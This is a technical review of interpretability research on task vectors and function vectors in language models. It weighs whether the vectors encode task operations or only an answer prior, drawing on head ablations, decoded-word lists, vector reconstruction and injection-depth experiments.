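The upper-case result is the clearest because the full prompt solves the mixed task perfectly, while the vector gets barely half of it right. With French and the past tense, the full prompt also fails about half the time, so part of the difficulty doesn't come from the vector.

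I don't think the rank argument explains these numbers, though, because it would also rule out a task that task vectors do well on. A rank-one matrix sends every query to a multiple of the same vector, so on its own it could not even turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", yet task vectors get 91% on that task. The rest must come from what Llama learned about letters in training, and once that contributes, we can no longer use the theorem to predict which tasks should fail.

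An answer prior accounts for the pattern at least as well. In copying and antonyms, both directions have the same answer class, so one prior suits every query. In the other tasks, the two directions have different answer classes, and the prior would favour both because both appear in the prompt. Dong and colleagues observe that on the mixed upper-case task the vector often yields the right letter in the wrong case, as we'd expect if the query supplied the letter and the prior favoured upper and lower case equally. They explain the antonym result by suggesting that opposites correspond to $y = -x$, but words like "hot" and "cold" occur in similar contexts and usually have similar representations.

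A proponent of the task reading could reply that the mixed prompt demonstrates two operations, and that the vector contains both without specifying when to use each. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it does show that these vectors fail to carry a rule of the form "change the case, whichever it is", even when the model makes no errors with the full prompt.

Dong and colleagues also replaced the state at each arrow of a prompt with a separate task vector, to supply several blended demonstrations at once. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, this raised Llama 13B's accuracy from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5%. The gain is in the predicted direction but small.

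### Recognition heads and learning heads

Yang and colleagues make the most direct case that these vectors work by favouring the possible answers. They score every head by what it writes at the last position. Let the columns of $U$ be the unembedding vectors of the labels in the demonstrations, such as "positive" and "negative". The recognition score of a head with output $a$ is the length of its projection onto the space that these columns span:

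$$\text{TR}(a) = \lVert P_U\, a\rVert, \qquad P_U = U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top$$

With two labels, this space is a plane in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. A high score means much of the head's output lies in the plane. The score doesn't show whether the output points towards the labels or away from them, or which label it promotes more.

The learning score concerns direction within that space. Let $\delta$ be the unembedding vector of the correct label minus that of a wrong one, averaged over the wrong labels. Then

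$$\text{TL}(a) = \frac{a\cdot\delta}{\lVert P_U\,a\rVert} = \lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $\delta$ and the projected output. The second expression follows because $\delta$ lies in the span of the labels. A head scores high if it favours the correct label over the others, however weakly it does so.

For each of seven classification datasets, including film-review sentiment, question types and inference between sentences, Yang and colleagues computed both scores over 50 prompts and took the top 3% of heads on each score. In Llama 3 8B, their main model, that is about 30 of 1,024 heads. The two groups overlapped little. Recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels, while learning heads attended mainly to the query.

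Recognition heads overlap with induction heads much more than learning heads do. An induction head attends to the tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token, and copies them. At the last colon of a prompt, it attends to the words that followed the earlier colons, which are the answers. On average, the top 10% of induction heads ranked about 20% of the way down the ranking for recognition and about 50% of the way down the ranking for learning. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads help in-context learning mainly by identifying the set of labels.

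One reason for caution is that the induction heads were identified by their total attention from the last colon to the label tokens, and a head that attends to labels would tend to write something related to labels. Todd and colleagues found that the function-vector heads they selected had the same attention pattern on demonstrations, but some didn't behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. So at least some function-vector heads do something more specific than general copying.

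The order in which word scores change across the model's layers fits the priming reading well. Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the states at successive layers for a full prompt. The correct label overtook the wrong ones after only a few layers, but words outside the label set still scored far higher than any label. The labels overtook those words much later. Between these two points, an equal boost to all labels would be enough to make the correct label the top prediction.

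### What happens when the heads are removed or injected

Removing the recognition heads reduced the share of predictions that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of valid labels by only about 10%, so the model usually still answered with a label, but often the wrong one. Guessing among the labels would give an average accuracy of 40.5% on these datasets.

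Yang and colleagues then changed the prompts to test whether the two kinds of head have different roles. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, removing the learning heads had almost no effect, since there was no usable mapping to learn. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary tokens such as digits, removing the recognition heads had little effect. When they reversed the labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy against the true labels, presumably because the model no longer followed the reversed mapping.

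For the steering experiments, Yang and colleagues built a function vector from each group of heads, averaging over 50 prompts, and injected it at the middle layer of a zero-shot run. Vectors from recognition heads raised accuracy to about the level of ordinary in-context learning. Vectors from learning heads had much weaker effects, except in the two Qwen models, where both kinds worked equally well. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models recognized the task without help, since their zero-shot accuracy was above 20%, considerably higher than that of the other models.

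They conclude that recognition heads explain why task vectors work. I find this plausible for classification with a few familiar labels. After reading a glowing review, a model probably already rates "positive" as more likely than "negative", and mainly needs something to make both words more likely as answers. But the experiment doesn't compare the two groups of heads under equal conditions.

Averaging puts the learning heads at a disadvantage. These heads attend to the query and push towards the correct label for that query. Some of the 50 queries call for "positive" and others for "negative", so the pushes largely cancel, and the average cannot indicate which label a new review should get. The weak result is therefore poor evidence about whether the learning heads matter in an ordinary prompt, where removing them clearly does harm. The learning score also ignores magnitude, so it can select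 heads whose outputs hardly move the state.

To make the recognition vectors, Yang and colleagues select heads by how much of their output lies in the label space, but then inject the whole output. If only the label words mattered, injecting the projection $P_U a$ should work equally well, and injecting the remainder, $a - P_U a$, should do nothing. Without that comparison, the vectors' success could also come from task information that the same heads carry in the other dimensions.

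### Free-form answers

The results change when the answers don't come from a short list. Yang and colleagues asked models to write a positive or negative film review in 30 words or fewer, and had another language model rate the reviews from 0 to 10 for coherence and for matching the requested sentiment. Vectors from learning heads raised the ratings significantly more than vectors from recognition heads or random ones, except in Yi 34B, where steering lowered the ratings below the zero-shot level. The two Qwen models wrote better reviews with learning-head vectors than with full prompts, but they also wrote better reviews with no demonstrations than with eight.

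They repeated the experiment on book reviews written by people and used a much larger set of sentiment labels, such as "captivating" and "anticlimactic". Learning heads again performed better.

This is weaker evidence against the priming reading than it appears, although on its face it contradicts the idea that task vectors work by recognition alone. A review has no fixed set of possible first words, so Yang and colleagues calculated both scores for the film reviews from the words "positive" and "negative". Those words come from the instruction, and a good review needn't contain either, so there is little reason to expect a head selected for writing towards them to help with the review itself. In a fairer version of the priming reading, the vector would favour words that are common in film reviews, which the recognition score doesn't measure.

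A task that combines capitals and antonyms is closer to the tasks in which function vectors were first found. Given a prompt such as "France, big → Paris, small", the model has to produce the capital and then the antonym. Yang and colleagues identified the heads for each half separately, then removed the heads for one half while testing the other. Removing one half's learning heads did little damage to the other half. Removing its recognition heads reduced both accuracy and the share of valid answers, even though capitals and adjectives have no words in common. So the same heads seem to write "capital" in one place and "adjective" in another, depending on the prompt. This agrees with the method of Todd and colleagues, who use one set of heads for all tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads pass on the kind of answer or a fuller description of the task, since either would differ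 between the two halves.

### Contributions from single demonstrations

The blending conjecture implies that each demonstration makes its own contribution to the vector, and *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* tests this in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. To isolate the contribution of demonstration $i$, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to everything except that demonstration and the query, and computed a function vector $v_i$ from what was left. They then fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

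$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The weights depend on the position of the demonstration and are the same for every prompt in a batch. In Gemma 2 2B, the fitted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and the fit explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average. Injecting the fitted vectors into zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vectors gave.

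Some additivity is unsurprising because a head's output is always a weighted sum over positions. But a fixed set of $w_i$ would not have fitted so many prompts if each added demonstration had completely changed the attention weights. Control fits with mismatched contributions did worse.

Additivity alone is compatible with both readings. The summed contributions could represent the task "give the capital of", or they could favor words like "Paris" and "Tokyo". How the heads weight the demonstrations might be more informative. In a second set of experiments, about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, "let: let" fits both the past tense and plain copying, while "make: made" fits only the past tense. The heads gave more attention to the unambiguous pairs. In one set of prompts, three of the ten past-tense demonstrations were unambiguous, and those three received 61%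 of the attention to demonstrations. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information with one another, the figure was 32%, close to the 30% of demonstrations that were unambiguous.

The heads favour demonstrations that reveal the task. This fits the task reading, but a head that responded only to how typical the answers are could produce the same preference, because the unambiguous pairs mostly contain the more revealing answer words as well. "Made" can only be a past form, whereas "let" can be present or past. In English to French, the ambiguous pair is "menu: menu" and the unambiguous one is "soldier: soldat", and only "soldat" is distinctively French. Telling the two explanations apart would require pairs with equally typical answer words, where the relation between input and output is clearer in some than in others.

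The exchange of information between demonstrations could improve the vector by changing how much attention each demonstration receives or by changing what each one contributes. The researchers ran the model with each effect switched on separately and measured the accuracy of the resulting vectors. Changes in attention raised accuracy more, and more consistently, than changes in content, which sometimes lowered it.

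These findings also count against one feature of the linear model, that attention is higher for demonstrations whose inputs resemble the query. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the query changed the total attention the demonstrations received much more than it changed how the heads divided that attention among them. Capitalization was an exception, and the query also mattered more for ordinary country-capital prompts than for the past tense.

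### When a pooled vector identifies the task

A vector formed by averaging over a prompt can hold more than a list of likely answers, at least in a small network. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by Markov chains. Each chain has the same ten states but its own probabilities for moving from one state to the next. To predict the next state, the network needs to work out which chain generated the sequence. All chains share one answer class, and the right prediction depends on the current state, which plays the role of the query.

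When the training set contained few chains, the network memorized them. Its second attention layer then averaged over the whole sequence to form a task vector,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

where $\lambda$ turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and $\psi$, the last perceptron, combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one.

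Because $\lambda$ is nonlinear, the average can preserve which state followed which. If $\lambda$ were linear, it would have the form $As_{i-1} + Bs_i$, and the average would reflect only how often each state occurs, like an answer prior. A linear blend of countries and capitals loses their pairing in the same way.

An average of this kind is well suited to identifying the chain. If all chains are equally likely beforehand and we ignore the starting state, the probability of chain $c$ given the sequence satisfies

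$$\log p(c\mid s_0,\dots,s_n) = \text{const} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log T_c(s_{i-1}\to s_i)$$

where $T_c$ is the chain's table of transition probabilities. Each pair of states adds its own piece of evidence about which chain is in use. A vector that sums contributions from individual demonstrations, as the Gemma vectors approximately do, could therefore be collecting evidence about the task.

Gibson and colleagues found that the vector represents the posterior, the probability of each chain given the sequence. Linear decoders recovered these probabilities from the vector better than they recovered the transition statistics. The chains' transition tables are stored in the network's weights, and the vector indicates which one to use. When the researchers patched the vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the network applied B's table to the current state of A's sequence to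 predict the next state. A fixed preference for certain states could not produce this result, because the prediction depends on the current state.

This is a clear case of the task reading and closely resembles Todd and colleagues' claim that function vectors are references to procedures stored elsewhere in the model. But the result depended on the training data. With more than about 94 chains, the network first developed an induction head, which estimates the transitions directly from the sequence, and began to memorize the chains only later, if at all. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 chains, the network would never memorize them.

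Training also strongly rewarded the small network for forming a vector that identified the chain, because the next state depended on the current one and state frequencies alone predicted it poorly. A language model may not be rewarded in the same way, since an answer prior is often enough for a task like naming capitals.

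## Which words a function vector decodes to, and whether they are enough

If a function vector directly makes certain answers more likely, those answers should appear among its decoded words. Todd and colleagues found that for most tasks in GPT-J, the highest-scoring decoded words were possible answers. But some vectors steer GPT-J well even though they decode to nonsense, and others hardly steer it despite decoding to a perfect list of answers.

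### Function vectors in GPT-J

| Task | Five highest-scoring words |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Capitalization | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Sentiment of a review | positive and negative (each with and without a leading space), neutral |
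| Athlete to sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Synonyms | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |
| English to French | a line-drawing symbol, "masc", a garbled fragment, "embr", "è" |

The priming reading predicts the first six rows. We would also expect them from a vector that blends the outputs of many demonstrations, since the blend keeps what those outputs have in common.

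The capitals at the top of the first list are all famous. Favoring famous capitals would make it harder to answer "Nairobi" after "Kenya", because London already benefits from being a common word. Yet GPT-J names 83.2% of capitals correctly with this vector. Either the model's association between Kenya and Nairobi is strong enough to overcome the disadvantage, or the later layers change the vector's effect so that it no longer matches the decoded scores. In both cases, we shouldn't treat the decoded scores as the boost $b(y)$ that each word receives in the output.

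The antonym vector fits better with the view that function vectors encode tasks. It decodes to "wrong", which could be an answer, but also to "counterpart" and "negate", which describe the relation between a word and its antonym. The synonym vector's list contains "adjective", "noun" and "slang", which look more like dictionary labels than synonyms.

The translation vectors are the hardest to interpret. The top five words for French, German and Spanish all include the line-drawing symbol, the garbled fragment and "è". These shared items can't determine which language the model uses, yet with the French vector GPT-J gives the right French word 44.7% of the time. The information that selects French must be further down the list, or in a form that doesn't look like French words when decoded.

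The sentiment and sport vectors have the opposite problem. They decode to exactly the right words, but Todd and colleagues found that injecting them has little effect on zero-shot accuracy. If the sentiment vector made GPT-J answer "positive" or "negative" after every review, the model should get a good share of reviews right even if it chose between the two at random. The injected vector may be too weak to do this, or later layers may not carry its effect through to the output. The decoded words are therefore a poor guide to an injected vector's effect.

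### Task vectors in three models

Hendel and colleagues decoded their task vectors in the same way. The table gives the four highest-scoring words for each vector and the model's zero-shot accuracy with that kind of vector.

| Task | LLaMA 13B | Pythia 12B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Paris, its, capital, central (84%) | the, in, a, C (58%) | London, Paris, New, West (72%) |
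| French to English | Mason, gram, immer, Santi (54%) | in, and, m, d (68%) | other, name, the, true (66%) |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | cin, thats, gram, Lorenzo (96%) | in, t, m, r (86%) | getting, storing, working, moving (88%) |
| Previous letter | e, y, unknown, alphabet (34%) | r, b, a, d (24%) | b, c, v, g (36%) |

In GPT-J, the top 20 words decoded from the vector for "-ing" forms are all "-ing" forms. The top 20 for capitals include at least nine national capitals, but also Chicago and Philadelphia, so the vector seems to promote well-known cities rather than strictly capitals. The results for French to English are ambiguous. They include "other", "name" and "true", which look unrelated to the task, but nearly any common English word could be the translation of some French word, so the list may reflect a very large set of possible answers.

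LLaMA 13B's lists also contain words that describe the task, which Hendel and colleagues emphasize. Examples are "English" and "translate" for translating French to English, and "alphabet" and "preceding" for finding the previous letter. None of these words appeared in the prompts. "Preceding" is the most interesting because a preference for letters could not distinguish finding the previous letter from finding the next one, and this word does.

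However, the researchers picked out these words by eye from lists of 20 words, most of which have no clear connection to the task. Geva and colleagues' annotators found patterns in 16% of the words that random vectors favoured in GPT-2, so we should expect a few words to seem related to the task by chance. Even if the state contains the idea of "preceding", the later layers may not use it.

Pythia 12B's vectors decode mostly to single letters and very common words, although its vector for "-ing" forms reaches 86% accuracy. LLaMA 13B's vector for the same task reaches 96%, even though its list of decoded words is nearly unreadable. Here too, how well a vector works seems largely unrelated to the words it decodes to.

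### Vectors that steer well and decode to fragments

In newer models, Nadaf found almost no answers among the decoded words. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The 12 tasks include antonyms, capitals, translation into Spanish, colours of objects, past tenses, plurals, and spelling tasks such as giving a word's first letter or writing it backwards. Each task has eight prompt templates in four styles. The templates for capitals include "The capital of {X} is", "capital({X}) =" and "What is the capital of {X}?".

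Nadaf computed a separate difference of averages for every combination of task and template, using five demonstrations per prompt. The scoring was more lenient than in the GPT-J experiments, since an answer usually counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens. With the best layer and strength, the vectors produced the right past tense 82–98% of the time and the right plural 85–100% of the time, depending on the model.

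Nadaf then decoded the vectors and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring words were correct outputs for any query in the task. The averages ranged from 0.3% to 3.5%, or fewer than two words in 50. Even for tasks with more than 90% steering accuracy, the top words included fragments such as "deo", "aday" and "oman". Nadaf cites this as evidence that function vectors are computational instructions.

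The exception was the first-letter task. In the base version of Llama, about 82% of the top words for this vector were single characters. Nadaf interprets this as evidence that the vector captures the operation of extracting a character, because the list doesn't single out the correct letter. But the vector is the same for every query, so it can't single out the correct letter whether it encodes the task or only makes letters more likely. A vector that only made letters more likely would also decode mostly to single characters.

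Nadaf says the projections replicate and extend what Todd and colleagues observed. Both studies find that the top words cannot account for the steering. But Todd and colleagues found that most vectors decode to possible answers, while Nadaf found that almost none do.

### Why the lists might differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Todd and colleagues printed five words per task and judged whether they were the right kind of word. Nadaf counted only words from the task's own dataset, which has between 60 and 95 pairs. English has thousands of past-tense verbs, so a list like "received, changed, killed, answered" would score zero if none of them were among the 90 in the dataset. The scoring can't explain fragments like "aday", but it does make the percentages for open-ended answer classes too low.

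The top 50 words may also be the wrong place to look for an answer prior. An odd fragment can have the highest decoded score without competing with the answer. Suppose that after "Peru:" the fragment has a probability of one in a billion and the vector adds 6 to its logit. Its weight becomes

$$10^{-9}\times e^{6} \approx 4\times 10^{-7}$$

which is still negligible. If "Lima" starts at 5% and gains 4, it becomes the top answer easily, even though the vector favours the fragment more. A more sensitive measure would compare the average score of all capitals with the average score of other plausible words. A vector could do well on that comparison without a single capital in its top 50.

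The subtraction in Nadaf's method may matter even more. A prompt like "The capital of Peru is" already asks for a capital. If its wording adds $b_0(y)$ to the logit of each capital, and the demonstrations raise this to $b_1(y)$, then subtracting one average from the other leaves roughly

$$b_1(y) - b_0(y)$$

Most of the answer preference may cancel out. The steered prompt has the same kind of wording, so it supplies $b_0$ itself and the vector doesn't need to. In this case, the decoded words are little evidence of what a vector would need to contain to work on a bare prompt like "Q: Peru A:".

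The wording of the prompt is not enough, though. Without demonstrations, the base version of Llama named only 8% of capitals correctly, compared with 66.5% on average with the vectors. The vectors may have supplied either the missing operation or the expectation that the answer comes immediately, without an introductory phrase. The second possibility would explain why the vectors don't decode to capitals.

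The vectors also differ in which layers they come from. Nadaf's vectors tend to work best in early layers, where decoding with the unembedding often fails. The GPT-J vectors combine heads from different depths, and one of the ten selected heads is in layer 24 of 28. A head this close to the output probably writes in a form that the unembedding can decode easily, so it could produce many of the readable words while heads from earlier layers produce the steering. Decoding each head's average output separately would test this.

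To correct for differences between layers, Nadaf trained a translator for each layer. It rescales every coordinate of a state and adds an offset to match the final layer's state as closely as possible. This increased the average share of correct words only from 1.8% to 2.3%. But the translator can't rotate a vector, so it won't make capitals readable if a middle layer represents them with a different combination of coordinates than the final layer does.

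Normalization has a smaller but more easily overlooked effect. In GPT-J it has the form

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\odot\frac{v-\mu(v)\mathbf 1}{\sigma(v)} + \beta$$

where $\mu(v)$ and $\sigma(v)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Dividing by $\sigma(v)$ removes the vector's length, so Nadaf's lists can't be incoherent merely because the vectors are short. Their average lengths in fact range from about 10 in Mistral to about 280 in Gemma.

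The offset $\beta$ favours the same words whatever the vector is. This may be one reason why the same strange items appear in GPT-J's lists for all three languages. When we add $v$ to a much larger state $h$, the offset cancels, and the direct effect on the logits is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\,E\,\big(\gamma\odot(v-\mu(v)\mathbf 1)\big)$$

where $E$ is the unembedding. Decoding this expression would give a better idea of which words the vector itself promotes. Llama, Mistral and Gemma use a simpler normalization without an offset, so this can't explain their results.

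A few coordinates with extreme values can also distort the decoding. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* cites earlier findings that such coordinates dominate measures of similarity between states but contribute little to behaviour, so it centres its measurements. Subtracting one set of states from another removes these coordinates only if they have the same values in both.

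The models also differ. Hendel and colleagues' method produces readable lists in GPT-J but mostly unreadable ones in Pythia 12B, and Todd and colleagues' summed heads also decode to readable lists in GPT-J. GPT-J may be unusually easy to decode. Finding out how much the method matters would require applying the original method to Llama 3.1 and Nadaf's to GPT-J, then counting the answers in the same way.

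### Rebuilding a vector from its decoded words

The decoded words may not be responsible for the steering, so Todd and colleagues built new vectors that decode to the same words and tested whether those vectors also steer the model.

Let $D(v)$ be the probability distribution that results from decoding a vector $v$, and let $Q = D(v_t)$ be the distribution for the original function vector. Todd and colleagues kept only the $k$ most likely words, which gives a new distribution $Q_k$, and searched for a vector that decodes to it:

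$$\hat v_k = \arg\min_v\, \mathrm{CE}(Q_k, D(v))$$

The cross-entropy CE is smallest when $D(v)$ equals $Q_k$. Minimizing it gave one rebuilt vector for the top 100 words and another for all of the roughly 50,000 words in GPT-J's vocabulary. Both were then injected into zero-shot prompts. The KL divergence in the table measures how far each rebuilt vector's distribution is from its target, with zero meaning a perfect match.

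| Task | Original vector | Top 100 words | KL | All words | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2 ± 2.0% | 4.8 ± 2.0% | 0.0033 | 39.6 ± 2.6% | 0.0137 |
| Capitalization | 70.5 ± 2.4% | 5.7 ± 2.2% | 0.0001 | 51.5 ± 11.6% | 0.0053 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 ± 2.7% | 58.1 ± 18.5% | 0.0002 | 29.0 ± 15.1% | 0.0019 |
| English to French | 44.7 ± 1.2% | 4.8 ± 1.7% | 0.0 | 42.0 ± 5.6% | 0.0056 |
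| Present to past tense | 19.7 ± 5.9% | 4.4 ± 1.4% | 0.0052 | 6.8 ± 2.6% | 0.0139 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 ± 3.4% | 23.3 ± 6.1% | 0.0 | 27.4 ± 4.7% | 0.0145 |

On four of the six tasks, vectors rebuilt to match the function vector's top 100 words give an accuracy of around 5%, about what GPT-J achieves on average with no vector. This rules out the simplest version of the priming reading, in which favouring the top words is enough to explain the function vector's effect. The failures on antonyms and French are the least surprising, because the top words for those tasks aren't answers. The failures on capitalization and the past tense are more informative, because the top words are of the right kind and accuracy still stays near 5%.

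Capitals are an exception. A vector built only to favour the same 100 words gets 58.1% of them right. It was not deliberately given any information about which capital belongs to which country, so this is the best evidence in the experiment that an answer prior can account for much of the accuracy on this kind of task. The plural vector also keeps about half of its effect.

The top-100 test is also harsher on the priming reading than it seems. $Q_k$ gives every word outside the top 100 a probability of zero, so the search pushes all of those words down, including correct answers. We can calculate how strongly. If $S$ is the set of the top 100 words, then

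$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_k \,\|\, D(v)) \ge -\log D(v)[S]$$

where $D(v)[S]$ is the total probability of the words in $S$. A divergence of 0.0002 therefore means that all the other words together have at most 0.02% of the probability. A capital that ranked 150th in the original list is now as unwelcome as any other word.

An answer prior would have to make the whole class of answers more likely. The capitals dataset has 197 pairs, so 100 words could cover about half of the answers. The antonym dataset has 2,398 pairs and the French one 4,705, so 100 words could cover only a few per cent of the answers, even if all of them were answers. We would expect the test to fail on such tasks whether or not the original vector works by priming.

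Matching all the words avoids this problem. Accuracy then recovers to 82% of the original value for antonyms and 94% for French, but only to about 35% for capitals and past tenses. Todd and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that promoting the same words by the same amounts is not enough.

For capitals, matching more words lowers the accuracy from 58.1% to 29.0%, which is the opposite of the expected direction. The errors are wide, but if they are standard deviations over five random seeds, as elsewhere in the paper, the difference is about 2.7 standard errors and may not be chance. Perhaps removing the lower-ranked words makes the rebuilt vector favour capitals more purely than the original did. That would improve accuracy if the vector works as an answer prior, but the improvement would be odd if the vector had to specify an operation. With so few seeds, this explanation is only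 tentative.

### What an exact match would prove

The test with all words has a more basic limitation. GPT-J's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, while the decoded distribution has about 50,000 probabilities, so matching the distribution perfectly would nearly reproduce the original vector.

To see this, let $u$ be the vector after normalization but before the learned rescaling, so $u = (v-\mu(v)\mathbf 1)/\sigma(v)$. Suppose that another vector $v'$, with normalized form $u'$, decodes to exactly the same probabilities. Equal probabilities mean that the logits can differ only by a constant $c$ that is the same for all words:

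$$E\,\big(\gamma\odot(u-u')\big) = c\,\mathbf 1$$

If the columns of $E$ are linearly independent, which is what full column rank means, different inputs always give different logits. If, in addition, no input raises all logits equally and no entry of $\gamma$ is zero, the equation can hold only for $u = u'$. The two original vectors are then related by

$$v' = a\,v + m\,\mathbf 1, \qquad a > 0$$

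Two vectors that match exactly can differ only in length and in a constant added to every coordinate, because normalization removes both. An exact match therefore fixes 4,094 of the 4,096 degrees of freedom.

The full unembedding therefore preserves all the information in $v$ apart from those two numbers, whether the vector encodes an operation, a list of capitals or random noise. Todd and colleagues' claim that function vectors cannot be reduced to a probability distribution over words holds for the top 100 words but not for the whole vocabulary. If the unembedding has full column rank, no directions are orthogonal to it, which rules out Nadaf's suggestion that steering uses such directions. Some directions may still change the logits only slightly or spread their effect over many unrelated words.

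Why, then, do the vectors rebuilt from all the words work less well than the originals? Their distributions match closely but not exactly, and KL divergence is not very sensitive to errors in improbable words:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,D) = \sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{D(w)}$$

The divergence weights each word by its probability $Q(w)$. A group of words with a combined probability of 0.1% could contain tens of thousands of words. If the rebuilt vector set all their logits too low by 2, making them about seven times less likely than they should be, the divergence would be only about 0.0011, less than the 0.0019 in the table for capitals. The rebuilt vector can therefore differ from the original in many directions even though the two distributions look almost identical.

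Matching the scores of even the probable words may constrain some directions of the vector only loosely. Full column rank guarantees that every direction changes the logits, but not that it changes them by much. If moving the vector a long way in some direction barely affects the final scores, the search can get that direction wrong and still match them closely. The matching uses the unembedding at the end of the model, but the vector is injected at layer 9, so the layers just after the injection could still respond strongly to that direction.

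The rebuilt vector may also have the wrong length. Normalization removes length before decoding, so the search doesn't favor vectors as long as the original. But length matters when we add the vector to the residual stream, because a vector that is too short has little effect and one that is too long can disrupt the model. A difference in length could explain part of the gap between 83.2% and 29.0%.

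The column for the top 100 words has the opposite limitation, because it leaves most of the vector undetermined. The relative probabilities of 100 words give only 99 equations for 4,096 coordinates, and suppressing all other words doesn't bring the rest of the vector closer to the original. The reconstructed vector's failure shows that the original's effect depends on more than its top words, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is an operation, the lower-ranked answers, or just the correct length.

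A better test of the priming reading would match the scores of all the words in the answer class, leave other words' scores free, and give the rebuilt vector the original length. It would also measure accuracy after adding a random vector of the same length as $\hat v - v_t$ to the original. If that lowers accuracy just as much, the rebuilt vector's lower accuracy shows only that the steering is sensitive to error.

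### Subtracting the usual response to the words in the prompt

The subtraction method in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* can also help separate a vector's content from the words in the demonstrations. The method predicts each head's output from how much one word usually attends to another and what the head usually passes on. The prediction depends on which words the prompt contains but not on their order, so it is the same for "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" and "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:".

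The remainders after subtraction, averaged over prompts for a task, still work as function vectors, with accuracy comparable to vectors from heads chosen by patching. So the steering doesn't depend on a head's usual response to words like "Paris" and "Tokyo". The subtracted prediction is the same for correct and shuffled pairs, so anything the heads have extracted about which answer belongs to which country must be in the remainder.

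But the remainder can also contain an answer prior. The researchers split it exactly into two parts, one from unusual attention and the other from information that the attended words have picked up from this particular prompt. If a head attends more than usual to "Paris" and "Tokyo" but passes on only their ordinary content, the first part would contain a preference for capitals. A representation of the operation would more likely be in the second part, for example if the state at "Paris" encodes that the word follows its country's name. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, both parts carry information about in-context learning, so the combined remainder's success fits either reading. Injecting the two parts separately would be more informative.

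## What injection changes in later layers and in the output

An injected vector can affect the output in two ways. It stays in the residual stream and changes the word scores directly, and it also changes what the later layers compute. Let $u_k$ be everything that layer $k$ adds to the last token's state in an ordinary run, and $u'_k$ what it adds after the injection. Injecting $v$ after layer $\ell$ changes the final state by

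$$h'_L - h_L = v + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}\left(u'_k - u_k\right)$$

The direct contribution, $v$, is the same whichever layer receives the injection. The sum over later layers shrinks as the injection moves to later layers, and it is zero when the injection comes after the last layer. Comparing injections at different depths therefore shows how much of the effect depends on the later layers.

### The drop in late layers

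Todd and colleagues injected their vectors at each layer in turn. Accuracy is highest when the vector is injected in early and middle layers, and it drops sharply about two thirds of the way through the model. The drop comes around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and after layer 48 of 80 in the 70-billion version. The largest models show the strongest effect and the steepest drop.

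"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" argues that if the vector only raised the scores of certain words, the residual stream would carry that increase to the output equally well from any layer. Injecting the vector in late layers does almost nothing, so the paper concludes that it must trigger nonlinear computations in the middle layers. The paper contrasts this with the word offsets that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described in 2023, which work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones, as we would expect from vectors that act directly on word scores.

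The equation supports the first half of this argument. After a late injection, $v$ is almost the only change, and it rarely makes the right answer the top choice. Because $v$ contributes exactly the same amount when injected at layer 9, most of the success there must depend on how the later layers respond to it.

But the layer curves of Todd and colleagues measure only how often the right answer ranks first, so they can't show whether late injection still produces a weaker preference for capitals. A late injection could raise every capital's logit by 2 and still have zero accuracy if some other word's logit remains higher.

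The drop is also less uniform than the argument implies. On tasks whose answer appears in the prompt, such as picking the one fruit from a list of animals, GPT-J's accuracy varies little with the injection layer. Perhaps the words in the list are already likely answers, so a small effect from the injection is enough to produce the right one. But Llama 2 70B often shows the sharp drop on these tasks too.

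### Whether the vector is too small in late layers

Transformers normalize the state before each layer's components use it, so an injected vector $v$ affects the next layer roughly in proportion to $v/\sigma(h)$, where $\sigma(h)$ measures the size of the state. If the state is three times larger in late layers, the same vector has a third of the influence there. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports this kind of growth in Gemma 3, which could explain why a function vector has little effect in late layers.

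Injecting the function vector $v$ at a different layer would not change its direct contribution, because $v$ reaches the final state with the same length from every layer. The failure of late injection shows that this contribution is too weak at the vector's original length. A longer vector might raise the scores of the right words enough to produce them. Multiplying $v$ by 2, 5 or 10 in the late layers would test this, but the closest experiments rescale other kinds of vector.

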